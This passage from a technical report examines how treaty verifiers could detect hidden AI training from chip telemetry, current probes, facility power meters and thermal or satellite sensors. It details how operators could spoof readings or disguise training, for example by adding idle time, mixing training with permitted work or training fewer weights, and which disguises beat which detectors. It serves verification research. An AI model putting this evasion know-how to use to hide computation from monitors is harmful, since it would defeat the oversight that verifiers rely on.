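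The parts for a probe are fairly cheap. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for a follow-up to the on-chip study, budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil, $200 for a converter that digitizes the signals of several sensors, and $5 for each Hall sensor. At those prices, a separate coil and converter for each of 10,000 chips would cost $3.5 million, excluding the cost of installing and guarding them. The probes would also produce a lot of data, but taking 38,000 two-byte readings a second would reduce it from 1.7 terabytes to about 6.6 gigabytes per chip per day.

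Collecting on-chip readings adds almost no overhead, but more detailed monitoring can add a lot. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which uses an Nvidia tool to record the chip's internal activity and makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

Whether a verifier can trust the readings depends on who controls the computer. A cloud company can usually trust them when it monitors its customers, because the customers control their own programs but not the underlying system. An operator that owns the chips also controls the software that passes on the readings, and could replace the real readings with ones recorded during approved work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would help in that case.

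Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their results depend on new hardware protections. The monitoring program would have to get the readings from a part of the chip that the operator cannot alter. The hardware would have to sign the readings with a stored key, adding a fresh code each time so that the operator could not reuse old readings. The verifier would also need proof that the operator had not modified the monitoring program.

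A simple external meter could provide a partial check in the meantime. On a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a smart plug at the wall. For 13 undisguised workloads, including an idle chip, the best fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

with a typical error of 38 watts. A plug of this kind would easily expose an operator who reported 300 watts while the chip drew 600. It could not expose false readings of memory or processor use as long as the reported power was true.

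An external probe does not rely on the operator's software, so to fool it the operator would have to change the work itself or tamper with the equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the verifier would need access to the chip and probably a continuous presence on site, as well as seals or other protection for the probe and its data. Such access is much easier to arrange for a few sample chips than for a whole data center.

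Operators may also object to how much a fast probe can reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. A sensor limited to 38,000 readings a second might be a compromise, since their result suggests it would capture much less detail and still classify about 95 percent of the recordings correctly. They did not test whether this would be slow enough to protect an operator's secrets.

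## Can one meter on the building's supply detect training?

A verifier can clamp a facility meter to an incoming cable and seal it without going near the chips. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter detected at least 96 percent of large training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, as long as the operator did not try to hide them.

Training is harder to detect at this distance in most respects. The meter measures the combined power of every job in the building. It takes about ten readings a second, far too few to pick out the brief optimizer update that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could record. It can record the iteration cadence, but the cadence drifts as chips slow down and recover.

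Metering the whole building helps because synchronized power swings add up, while independent ones mostly cancel. On a single A100, the power-management cycle can be more prominent than the shallow rhythm of training. Across thousands of cards, the training rhythm should dominate because each card's controller runs independently.

### The simulated facility

In the simulated facility, one job uses 90 percent of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10 percent. The dominant job is either inference or a large training run, generated with Ko and Zhu's model plus a cadence that drifts over time. The small jobs run in both cases, so the detector has to find the large run's strong power cycle among their weaker ones.

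For each test, Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 five-minute traces of each kind. Their standard meter takes 20 readings a second with a random error of about half a percent. The error hardly matters because, in the frequency range they search, the fluctuations from simulated inference have about 10,000 times the spectral power of the meter noise.

### Following a rhythm that moves

A single spectrum of the whole trace shows a steady rhythm as a tall peak, but a drifting rhythm's peak spreads over many frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a line tracker, a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists later adopted in searches for gravitational waves.

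The tracker first subtracts the average power, so the facility's overall power level doesn't affect the result. It then cuts the trace into 16-second frames, each starting eight seconds after the previous one, so a five-minute trace yields 36 frames.

Next, it computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, which gives 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. Finer spacing would add little, because random variation in the length of training steps already makes the peak about 1/16 of a hertz wide.

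The tracker then measures how far each frequency stands out in its own frame:

L = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in the frame)

A contrast L of 0 means the frequency is as strong as the median, and 2.3 means it is ten times as strong. The tracker compares frequencies only within the same frame, so a general rise in the facility's fluctuations does not register as a rhythm.

Finally, the tracker looks for a path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that stays on high values of L without jumping around. The score of the trace is

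V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L<sub>j</sub>(k<sub>j</sub>) − λ Σ |k<sub>j</sub> − k<sub>j−1</sub>| ]

where N is the number of frames, k<sub>j</sub> is the position of the path in frame j, counted in steps of 1/16 hertz, and the maximum is over all possible paths. The penalty λ is 1. Moving one step between frames therefore costs one unit of contrast, and the move pays off only if it leads to frequencies that are strong enough to make up for it. This lets the path follow a drift of up to about 0.008 hertz per second.

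With 23 frequencies and 36 frames, there are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. The following grid has three frequencies and four frames. The first number in each cell is the contrast, and the number in brackets is the highest total of any path ending there.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
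| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.7) | 2.5 (5.2) | 2.2 (7.4) |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 (0.5) | 2.4 (3.7) | 0.9 (4.6) | 0.3 (4.9) |
| 0.8750 Hz | 2.3 (2.3) | 0.6 (2.9) | 0.1 (3.0) | 2.9 (6.5) |

A path could reach the middle cell of frame 2 from 0.8750 hertz with a total of 2.3 − 1 = 1.3, from 0.9375 hertz with 0.5, or from 1.0000 hertz with 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The first is highest, so the cell's total is 1.3 + 2.4 = 3.7. The algorithm discards the other two routes because whatever follows this cell would add the same amount to all three, so the first would always stay highest.

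The algorithm fills in the other cells in the same way and then picks the highest total in the last frame, 7.4. Tracing that total back gives a path that rises from 0.8750 to 0.9375 to 1.0000 hertz and stays there, with a score of 7.4/4 = 1.85. The strongest single value is the 2.9 in the last frame, but the best path leaves it out because the jump down would subtract 2 from the total. A rhythm fixed at any one frequency would score at most 5.9/4, or about 1.48. On the full grid, the same procedure takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

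The tracker finds a best path even in pure noise, so inference also gets a positive score. One inference trace that Kimpson and colleagues show scored 0.73, below their threshold of about 0.91. That threshold corresponds to a path that stays around 2.5 times as strong as the median after penalties.

### Results when the operator does not hide

Kimpson and colleagues measured drift as the standard deviation of the cadence. The tracker detected every training trace with a drift of up to 0.4 hertz, 99 percent at 0.8 hertz and 96 percent at 1.5 hertz. These drifts are very large. With a drift of 0.4 hertz, a run near one step per second spends about a third of its time below 0.6 or above 1.4 steps per second.

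A test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of traces when the cadence did not drift, but only 59 percent at 0.1 hertz of drift and 23 percent at 0.4. Another standard test never detected more than 3 percent, because it requires a rhythm to stay exactly regular for the whole five minutes, and random variation from step to step was enough to make it fail.

A benchmark built for comparison uses the average spectrum of each kind of simulated trace, which no real verifier would have. It detected every training trace at every level of drift. The two kinds of simulated trace can therefore be fully separated, and the tracker's few misses come from its method.

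### How fast the meter must be

Detection stayed near 100 percent at two readings a second, although a meter normally needs more than 3.4 to record a 1.7-hertz rhythm, the top of the tracker's range. The simulated meter has no filter to remove fast signals before sampling, so a 1.3-hertz rhythm appears as a false peak at 0.7 hertz. That peak is still narrow and within the search range, and the tracker can use a peak anywhere in that range. Detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second and to chance at one every two seconds.

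Relying on false peaks is risky in a real building. The 14.7-hertz oscillation that Dominion traced to UPS units would appear at 0.7 hertz on an unfiltered meter taking two readings a second, well within the range for training. A meter with a filter would avoid this but would need at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. Kimpson and colleagues expect a practical facility meter to take ten readings a second, well above that minimum.

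The averaging interval matters just as much. If training runs at exactly one step per second, a one-second average removes the power swing, because every interval contains the same mix of high and low power. A one-minute average removes the oven's one-minute cycle for the same reason. The table shows how much of the swing remains at this and other step rates.

| Cadence | Half-second average | One-second average |
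|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 90% | 64% |
| 1.0 Hz | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 30% | 21% |

Half-second averaging removes the swing completely only at 2 hertz, which is outside the search range, and the tracker still detected 94 percent of runs. With one-second averaging, it detected 32 percent.

The equipment between the chips and the meter can also suppress the rhythm in the power draw. Removing half of the swing in a frequency band around that rhythm changed the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100 percent of the swing near 1.0 to 1.2 hertz cut the rate to between 45 and 63 percent.

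### Which real meters are good enough

Grid companies already own meters that meet these requirements, though the ones they use for billing and routine operation do not.

| Meter | Typical readings | Can it record a training cadence? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One total every 15 to 60 minutes | No |
| Utility control system (SCADA) | One every 1 to 5 seconds | No |
| Power-quality meter in a building | Depends on model and settings | Sometimes |
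| Phasor measurement unit | 30, 60 or 120 a second | Yes |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands a second | Yes, if it records continuously |

The standard for phasor measurement units guarantees their accuracy for oscillations up to 2 hertz in the faster-responding class and 5 hertz in the other, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Both classes cover the tracker's whole range. Waveform recorders give more detail, but most save data only when a disturbance triggers them. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, recommends power-quality meters for detecting oscillations inside data centers but advises buyers to check that the meter has enough sensitivity and processing power.

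Even a phasor measurement unit can misrepresent faster signals. In October 2024, a cryptocurrency-mining site on the ERCOT grid produced a 23-hertz, 50-megawatt oscillation. A unit taking 30 readings a second showed it as 7.5 hertz and 25 megawatts, while a waveform recorder at the same place recorded the true values.

New grid rules may make suitable data more common. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Southern Company, a US utility, limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz and checks them in steps of 0.1 hertz. The utility on Long Island computes ten-second spectra for its limits between 1 and 5 hertz. A utility enforcing such rules must calculate much the same spectra as the tracker. A facility could obey Southern Company's limit and still have regular swings of several megawatts, which are easily large enough to detect. But the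 verifier would need access to the utility's readings and a reason to trust them, and both may be hard to get if the utility belongs to the government under inspection.

One meter may also not be enough for one building. The Dominion data center with the 0.4-hertz rhythm has two supplies that normally share the load equally. Mishra and colleagues found that when the swings attracted attention in July 2025, much of the load had moved to one supply, and the other showed no sign of the rhythm. A verifier has to meter every supply and add up simultaneous readings.

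### From five-minute windows to a whole day

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, a facility that does no training would set off about three alarms a day. If the windows were independent, only about one day in 18 would pass without an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at a level that two of 200 traces without training exceeded. With so few examples, the threshold is uncertain, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.6 percent, or one to ten false alarms a day.

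One remedy is for the verifier to ignore up to nine flagged windows a day and act on the tenth. If each window at an innocent facility independently had a 1 percent chance of being flagged, ten or more would be flagged on fewer than one day in a thousand. The drawback is that the verifier must choose the length of the observation period in advance.

The main method of Kimpson and colleagues allows the verifier to stop at any time. It compares each window's score V with those of 5,000 simulated innocent windows and calculates

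p = (1 + number of innocent windows that score at least V) / 5,001

A small p means that few innocent windows score so high. The test then converts p into a multiplier,

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies together the values of e from successive windows. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

This works like a series of bets against the operator's innocence. The verifier starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each window, which multiplies the money by e. At an innocent facility, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e averages 1, so the bets are fair. The chance that a gambler in a fair game ever turns one dollar into a thousand is at most one in a thousand, however long the game lasts. The false-alarm rate for the whole period of observation is therefore at most 0.1 percent.

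| p | Multiplier e |
|---|---|
| 1/5,001 (higher than every innocent window) | 35 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

If two windows score higher than every window without a large training run, the product reaches about 1,250, which is enough to trigger an alarm after ten minutes. If every window of a training run barely reached the top 1 percent, the alarm would take five windows, or 25 minutes. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, and this rate of 0.15 percent is consistent with the intended one. The counting rule raised two false alarms but detected fewer of the disguised runs on which Kimpson and colleagues compared the methods.

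The test detects training more slowly after a long period without it. A typical window without training multiplies the product by about 0.82, so after a day the product has shrunk to around 10<sup>−24</sup>. A training run that began then would need at least 18 near-perfect windows, or 90 minutes, to trigger an alarm. After a month without training, a run would need about 39 hours. The verifier could avoid these longer delays by restarting the test every day, but this would cause about one false alarm per meter every three years.

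The more serious problem is that the test assumes windows without training are independent and resemble the simulated ones. Combining windows removes random errors, but it magnifies the error if real windows consistently differ from the simulated ones. Suppose a real inference service has a faint but lasting rhythm, and all its windows score as high as the top 5 percent of simulated windows. Each window would then multiply the product by at least 2.2, and the test would wrongly flag the service as training within 45 minutes.

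### How realistic is the simulation?

Every trace in these tests came from a computer model. The training part has some support from measurements. Ko and Zhu reported that their model's traces broadly agreed with public data and engineers' experience, but they could not quantify the agreement without private facility data.

The simulated inference matters more because the false-alarm rate depends directly on it, and Kimpson and colleagues did not check it against measured traces. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training, which supports the basic distinction. But a verifier needs to know how often real inference produces a peak by chance, which this general statement does not establish.

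The simulated inference load fluctuates strongly, with a standard deviation of about 80 percent of its average, which may be a less cautious choice than it seems. Inference replaces the large training run instead of running beside it, so its fluctuations never mask that run's rhythm, but they do mask the rhythms of the eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the innocent traces. In a large facility with thousands of independent servers, the fluctuations of inference would mostly cancel, and the rhythms of those permitted jobs could stand out enough to cause false alarms.

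Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier set the threshold from the facility's own power traces, recorded when it is known to run no training. Someone would first have to confirm by other means that no training was running. A verifier could also use each recorded trace to generate artificial examples of power use without training.

The tracker is also less useful if an agreement permits small training runs, because it detects a rhythm but doesn't measure how much computing produces it. Total energy use is only a weak guide to that amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that a power meter alone sets only a loose limit on how much computation could be hidden.

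The tracker has not yet been tested at a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter but do not have the necessary equipment. Field tests are often lacking in this area. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of 160 documents, found no model of a specific data center that had correctly predicted a measured grid disturbance it was not fitted to. Those models describe how facilities react to voltage changes, not what their chips are doing, but the same shortage of public recordings limits them.

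Dominion's year of readings from one data center is probably the closest to a realistic trial, because it contains oscillations with both steady and drifting frequencies. Mishra and colleagues found that peaks in the spectrum moved continuously in December 2024, while similar peaks stayed still in 2025. But the workload was unknown, so nobody could check whether a tracker's alarms were correct.

The site's 0.2-hertz rhythm is below the tracker's range, but the tracker might still detect its second peak, at 0.4 hertz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for such peaks. If power is high for 70 percent of each cycle, the formula implies that the swing at 0.4 hertz would be 59 percent as large as the one at 0.2 hertz.

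Detecting slower rhythms would require longer frames. Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 1 hertz for the power swings of large training runs, and at 0.05 hertz one cycle lasts 20 seconds, which is longer than a frame. A 64-second frame would hold about three such cycles, but a five-minute window would then contain only eight overlapping frames, so the verifier would probably need longer windows too.

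## What does heat add?

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. *ETCInfer* (2026), which describes a scheduler for language-model inference, therefore treats a GPU board's heat output in watts as roughly equal to its power draw. Air or liquid carries the heat out of the building, so temperature sensors along the way give a second record of the power the chips used. This record lags behind the power draw and smooths out fast changes, because metal and water take time to warm up and cool down.

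### How heat blurs a power trace

The simplest model treats a server as one object with a heat capacity C, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, and a thermal resistance R, the number of degrees it warms for each watt it has to shed. When the power changes, the temperature moves toward a new level and completes 63 percent of the change in a time

τ = R · C

which engineers call the thermal time constant. If power swings at frequency f, the temperature swing is smaller than a very slow change of the same size would produce, by a factor of

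1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

Suppose the thermal time constant τ is 30 seconds. If power swings up and down once a second, the temperature swing is about 0.5 percent of the size it would reach if power changed slowly. At one swing a minute, it is 30 percent. A daily power cycle appears in the temperature almost unchanged, about 30 seconds late. A one-minute checkpoint pause would produce 86 percent of the temperature drop that a long pause would, but a five-second pause would produce only 15 percent.

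Time constants vary widely with the size of the object. *Predictive Software Scheduling as an Early-Warning Hint Layer* (2026) gives 80 milliseconds for a small optical component inside a chip package. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models eight GPUs with their metal parts and cooling water. Warming this assembly by one degree takes 12,000 joules, and without coolant flow its thermal resistance to the room air is 0.08 degrees per watt, so its time constant would be 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. Flowing coolant removes heat much faster. At 0.1 kilograms of water a second, a plausible rate for eight GPUs, the model's values imply a time constant of about 28 seconds.

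A building's water loop is slower still. If a hall gives off 6 megawatts of heat and its water warms by 10 degrees Celsius passing through, about 143 liters must flow every second. At that rate, a loop that holds 100 cubic meters takes about 12 minutes to replace its water, which is also its time constant if the water mixes well.

| Time constant | One cycle per second | One per minute | One per hour | One per day |
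|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds (part of a chip package) | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 28 seconds (eight GPUs with coolant flowing) | 0.6% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 minutes (water loop of a hall) | 0.02% | 1% | 62% | 100% |

The first of these time constants comes from a simulation, the second from manufacturers' datasheets and the third from the rough estimate above, so none is a measurement. Measured values for AI data centers would be more useful, but they seem to be lacking.

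The heat also passes through several stages. *HeatCache* (2026) models four stages in a liquid-cooled GPU: the chip, the plate that touches it, the coolant and the radiator. Each stage stores some heat and smooths what it receives from the one before. Two separate stages, each with a time constant of 30 seconds, would reduce a swing that repeats every second to about 0.003 percent of its original size.

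An analyst who knows the time constant can try to reverse the blurring by amplifying the fast swings. For a one-second rhythm and a time constant of 30 seconds, this multiplies both the swings and the sensor's errors by almost 190. In the eight-GPU model, a slow swing of 300 watts per GPU would change the temperature by about 5.5 degrees, but the same swing once a second would change it by only 0.03 degrees. A precise thermometer might still pick up this ripple in the spectrum of a long recording. No one appears to have tried this, and a power meter would detect the rhythm far more easily.

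### What the sensors can resolve

No published study appears to have told training from inference, or identified any other type of AI work, from heat alone. The available sensors differ greatly in detail and speed.

| Sensor | Finest detail | How often it gives a reading | Has anyone used it to tell training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip temperature | One chip, in whole degrees | About once a second | Only together with other readings |
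| Coolant temperature and flow | A server, rack or hall | Depends on the control system | No |
| Cooling equipment in ordinary satellite images | About 30 centimeters | Whenever a new image is available | No |
| Thermal images from drones or aircraft | A single machine | Once per flight | No |
| Thermal images from satellites | 3.5 to 100 meters | Every 16 days for Landsat 8, a US government satellite; several times a day planned for a commercial fleet | No |

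### Temperature at the chip

The chip's own sensor is closest to the source of the heat, so its readings should contain the most detail. But Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used one reading a second, which is too slow to capture most training cadences.

The temperature level is hard to interpret too. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates the temperature of a chip under steady load as

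T<sub>chip</sub> = T<sub>coolant</sub> + Q · R

where Q is the heat that the coolant removes and R is the resistance between chip and coolant. If the operator supplies coolant that is five degrees warmer, the chip also gets five degrees warmer without doing any more work. Identical machines can differ as well. *Thermal Prediction for Efficient Energy Management of Clouds using Machine Learning* (2020) reports processor temperatures up to 14 °C apart on similar servers that were all at 50 percent load.

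*A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) reports temperatures for the liquid-cooled GPUs that process signals from CHIME, a Canadian radio telescope. Over a month, the coolest of four GPU positions averaged 8.7 °C above the coolant and the warmest 19.2 °C, probably because the coolant passes the GPUs one after another and picks up heat on the way. A verifier would therefore need a separate baseline for each chip, and new ones whenever the operator changed the cooling.

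Security researchers have studied heat as a side channel, a physical effect that leaks information about a computer. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015) suggests that a program may have a thermal fingerprint, and that a trace that no longer matches it would reveal tampering. This is close to what a verifier needs, but the paper did not test it. The paper also notes that hiding the temperature readings does not fully stop the leak, because fan speed and small changes in the computer's clock also depend on temperature.

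Other side-channel work tries to estimate the amount of power used rather than identify the type of program. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) estimates a data center's power from sound. It cites a 2017 paper by Islam, Ren and Wierman on using a thermal side channel for power attacks in data centers shared by several customers.

### Coolant as a check on the power meter

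Heat is most useful for finding out whether electricity has reached the chips without passing through the verifier's meter. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to compare the meter's readings with the heat that leaves the site. In a liquid-cooled hall, the comparison needs a flow meter and two thermometers, one on the pipe going in and one on the pipe coming out:

heat removed = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

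Water has a specific heat of about 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If 2,400 kilograms of cooling water flow through a hall each second and warm by 10 degrees, the water is removing about 100 megawatts of heat. If a power meter shows 60 megawatts for the same hall, a cable or generator supplying the hall must be unmetered.

At the CHIME telescope, the temperature difference across the liquid-cooling units rose in proportion to the power use of the racks, which nominally draw 7 kilowatts each. But temperature alone indicates power use only if the coolant flow stays constant. In *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*, a valve controls the flow to each rack, a setup that operators might well use in practice. If the heat and the flow both double, the temperature rise stays the same, so a verifier who measures only temperature would miss the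 increase.

The inlet-air sensors that many data centers already have are even less suitable. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021) explains that industry guidelines call for a sensor at every fourth rack position in the cold aisles, where cool air enters the servers. Those sensors show whether the cooling works but not how much heat the servers add.

The check's precision depends on the temperature rise. If the rise is 10 degrees and the two thermometers are each off by 0.1 degrees in opposite directions, the error is 2 percent. A flow meter that is off by 1 percent brings the total to about 3 percent. At a 100-megawatt site, that is 3 megawatts, enough for 5,000 chips at 600 watts each. The check would expose a large bypass but could miss a medium-sized hidden cluster.

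A verifier also has to count all the heat. Liquid cooling usually leaves some heat in the air, and an operator could send the heat from hidden chips through a separate pipe to a river or another building. The outdoor equipment is a poor place to measure because it also gives off heat from the electricity the chillers use.

Measuring heat has one advantage over metering the building's supply, because a battery that smooths the supply does not smooth the heat from the chips. Thermal lag removes nearly all of a one-second rhythm, but the coolant could still show a cycle of several minutes that the battery hides from the meter. Filler work and power floors can hide the variation from both the meter and the heat measurements.

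### Cooling equipment seen from above

An outsider without access to the site can still look at its cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organization estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. They then calculate

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

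where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implied about 212.

Estimates are not usually this close. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. The estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values based on other evidence, such as the number of chips. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same values, so it would probably be less accurate at a new site. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a far larger error. An early estimate for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin came to an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts mistook air-cooled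 condensers for cooling towers.

Even a perfect count of the cooling equipment gives only the most heat the site can remove. A half-idle hall has the same chillers as a fully used one, so ordinary images set an upper limit on computing but don't show how much is being done. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in 2024 that such images could reveal much about the number, type or power use of the chips. It accepts that the images cannot show the chips themselves but argues that they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

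### Infrared images

Thermal cameras can distinguish running equipment from idle equipment. SatVu (2025), a British company, published a satellite image, with 3.5-meter pixels, of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company, the image shows which chillers and transformers were active. It could not have shown whether the site was mining bitcoin or training AI models, because a chiller gives off the same heat in either case.

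The image was about two years old when it appeared in December 2025, although SatVu described it as near-real-time. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* reports that the satellite stopped operating in December 2023. Its successor launched in March 2026 and became operational in June, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. The first images SatVu released from the new satellite showed energy sites, including an Indian oil refinery that the company judged to be running below full capacity.

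SatVu sells these images to investors who want to know when a data center starts operating. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the monitoring works regardless of weather, which is doubtful because clouds block thermal infrared. According to ESA, the planned fleet would view any building several times a day. In clear weather, this might be enough to follow a site's activity from week to week and perhaps to detect a strong daily cycle. Several views a day would still be tens of thousands of times too slow to detect a training rhythm.

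Drones and aircraft get closer and can fly below the clouds. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to work out when a data center has begun operating. Such images can also reveal unmetered generators. Gas Outlook (2026), a news site, describes how an environmental law group commissioned a flight over xAI's data center in Memphis. The thermal images showed heat from 33 of 35 gas turbines, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* reports that a drone recorded more than a dozen turbines running at another xAI site nearby in early 2026. A verifier could compare such a count with the number of generators the operator had declared.

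An operator who wants to hide a whole site may try to hide its heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster on the seabed that gives off 150 to 200 megawatts. They estimate how much it would warm the passing water:

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

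A 200-megawatt cluster 100 meters wide would warm the water flowing past it by 0.3 °C if the current were 0.17 meters a second and the heat mixed through 10 meters of water. Most coastal currents are faster, which would make the rise smaller, and the sea surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in relatively stable regions. Landsat 8 also has coarse, 100-meter pixels. HotSat-2 has much finer pixels but lacks the paired infrared channels needed to correct for water vapor and measure the sea's absolute temperature.

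A calm lake is a much worse hiding place, since Teague and colleagues calculate that the water would warm by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm surface layer does not mix with the deeper water. They expect a seabed site to be easier to detect from the ships that lay its power cables than from its heat. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that verifiers can count on finding secret data centers and would rather track the chips from the factory onward.

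## How easily can training be disguised?

An operator who cannot hide a whole site may try to hide training inside one that the verifier already watches. It might slow the work down, mix it with permitted work, change its timing or train fewer of the model's weights. In the 2026 tests, most disguises failed against a detector prepared for deception, but at least one worked part of the time against each type of sensor. The most successful disguises whose overhead is known cut training speed by at least a third or nearly doubled the computing needed. Scher and Thiergart had thought that a government would accept training that was 20 percent slower.

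| | Rahman and Tajdari: on-chip readings | Gargiulo and Kulp: external probe | Kimpson and colleagues: simulated facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises tested | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Usual result | 95.2% detected on average, for disguises missing from the classifier's examples | At least 99% detected for three of the four | At least 95% detected in 43 of 46 tests |
| Hardest case | 43–87% detected, for disguises built with knowledge of the classifier | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added test | Up to 73% of five-minute windows hidden, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day |
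| Price to the operator | Not measured | 28–69% lower training speed | 93–267% more compute for the same result |

These figures cannot be used to rank the sensors, because each team devised its own disguises, chose its own false-alarm rate and measured the overhead of disguise in its own way.

### Disguises at the chip

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote new disguises and then refitted their random forest with examples of them. A forest fitted only to undisguised work was easy to fool, and it missed every run of one disguise that regulated how busy the chip was. When the forest was fitted with examples of other disguises but not that one, it detected that disguise 80 percent of the time. Once it was fitted with examples of the disguise itself, it detected every run.

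The 95.2 percent is an average over 18 disguises, each tested on a forest trained without examples of it. The average overstates how well a verifier would do, because an operator would pick the disguise that works best. The best of those 18 slowed the training down, and the forest detected it only 59 percent of the time.

In the last round, the side disguising its training knew how the forest worked. The detection rate of the version it had studied fell as low as 6 percent. Rahman and Tajdari then refitted the forest with some of these new disguises and tested it on the others, which gave the 43 to 87 percent in the table. Those figures therefore apply to an operator whose knowledge of the forest is one version out of date. A verifier would have good reason to keep its classifier secret and change it often.

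Even a 43 percent detection rate might be enough if the verifier watches long enough. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If the forest flagged 43 percent of them, it would flag about 52, whereas in an hour of other work it would flag about four, given its false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. But this assumes that the flags are spread evenly over all disguised runs. The forest may instead flag some runs nearly all the time and others hardly ever, and the averages do not show which.

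With the external probe, training fewer parameters was the hardest disguise to detect. The weight update then takes up a tiny part of the five-second recording, so it barely affects features that describe the whole recording. Depending on the language model, a forest trained without disguised examples detected this disguise 30 to 74 percent of the time, and one trained with examples of the other three disguises detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time.

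Gargiulo and Kulp then added a test that looks for the update directly, as a short, deep dip in the current with mostly low frequencies. This raised detection to at least 98 percent. But they designed the test after seeing the disguise, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect a different one. They also set the test's threshold so that it caused no false alarms on the recordings they had, but it did cause some on recordings that weren't used to set the threshold.

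A forest trained on examples of all four disguises, but none from the language model it was tested on, detected the hardest disguise 86 to 100 percent of the time, even without the added test. A new disguise is evidently a bigger problem for the verifier than a new language model.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested two forest classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp against another team's disguise, in which training ran beside permitted inference on one H200. The forest trained without disguised examples missed every window of the hardest run. The forest trained with them caught that run, but it also flagged every window of permitted prefill as training, which would make it useless at a site that serves a language model.

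Differences in sampling rate and filtering between the two experiments may explain part of this failure, but they cannot easily explain all of it. A new forest fitted to 300 traces from the same chip and probe still caught only 0.6 percent of the hardest run's windows. Another forest was fitted to examples of ordinary training and of the permitted work on that chip, with no disguised examples. It caught all of the hardest run's windows, but wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of permitted decode windows. Including examples of the permitted work seems to have mattered more than including examples of the disguise.

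### Disguises at the building's supply

A facility meter cannot record the weight update, so an operator who wants to disguise training has to obscure the rhythm of the training steps. This is easy if the test checks for a peak at one fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues found that seven of their eight disguises hid a large share of training from such tests, and one hid 88 percent of windows without slowing the chips.

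The line tracker, which follows a moving rhythm, was much harder to evade. Adding idle time between steps hid at most 24 percent of windows from it and made each token take 159 percent longer to process. Adding still more idle time made each token take 375 percent longer and hid only 12 percent of windows.

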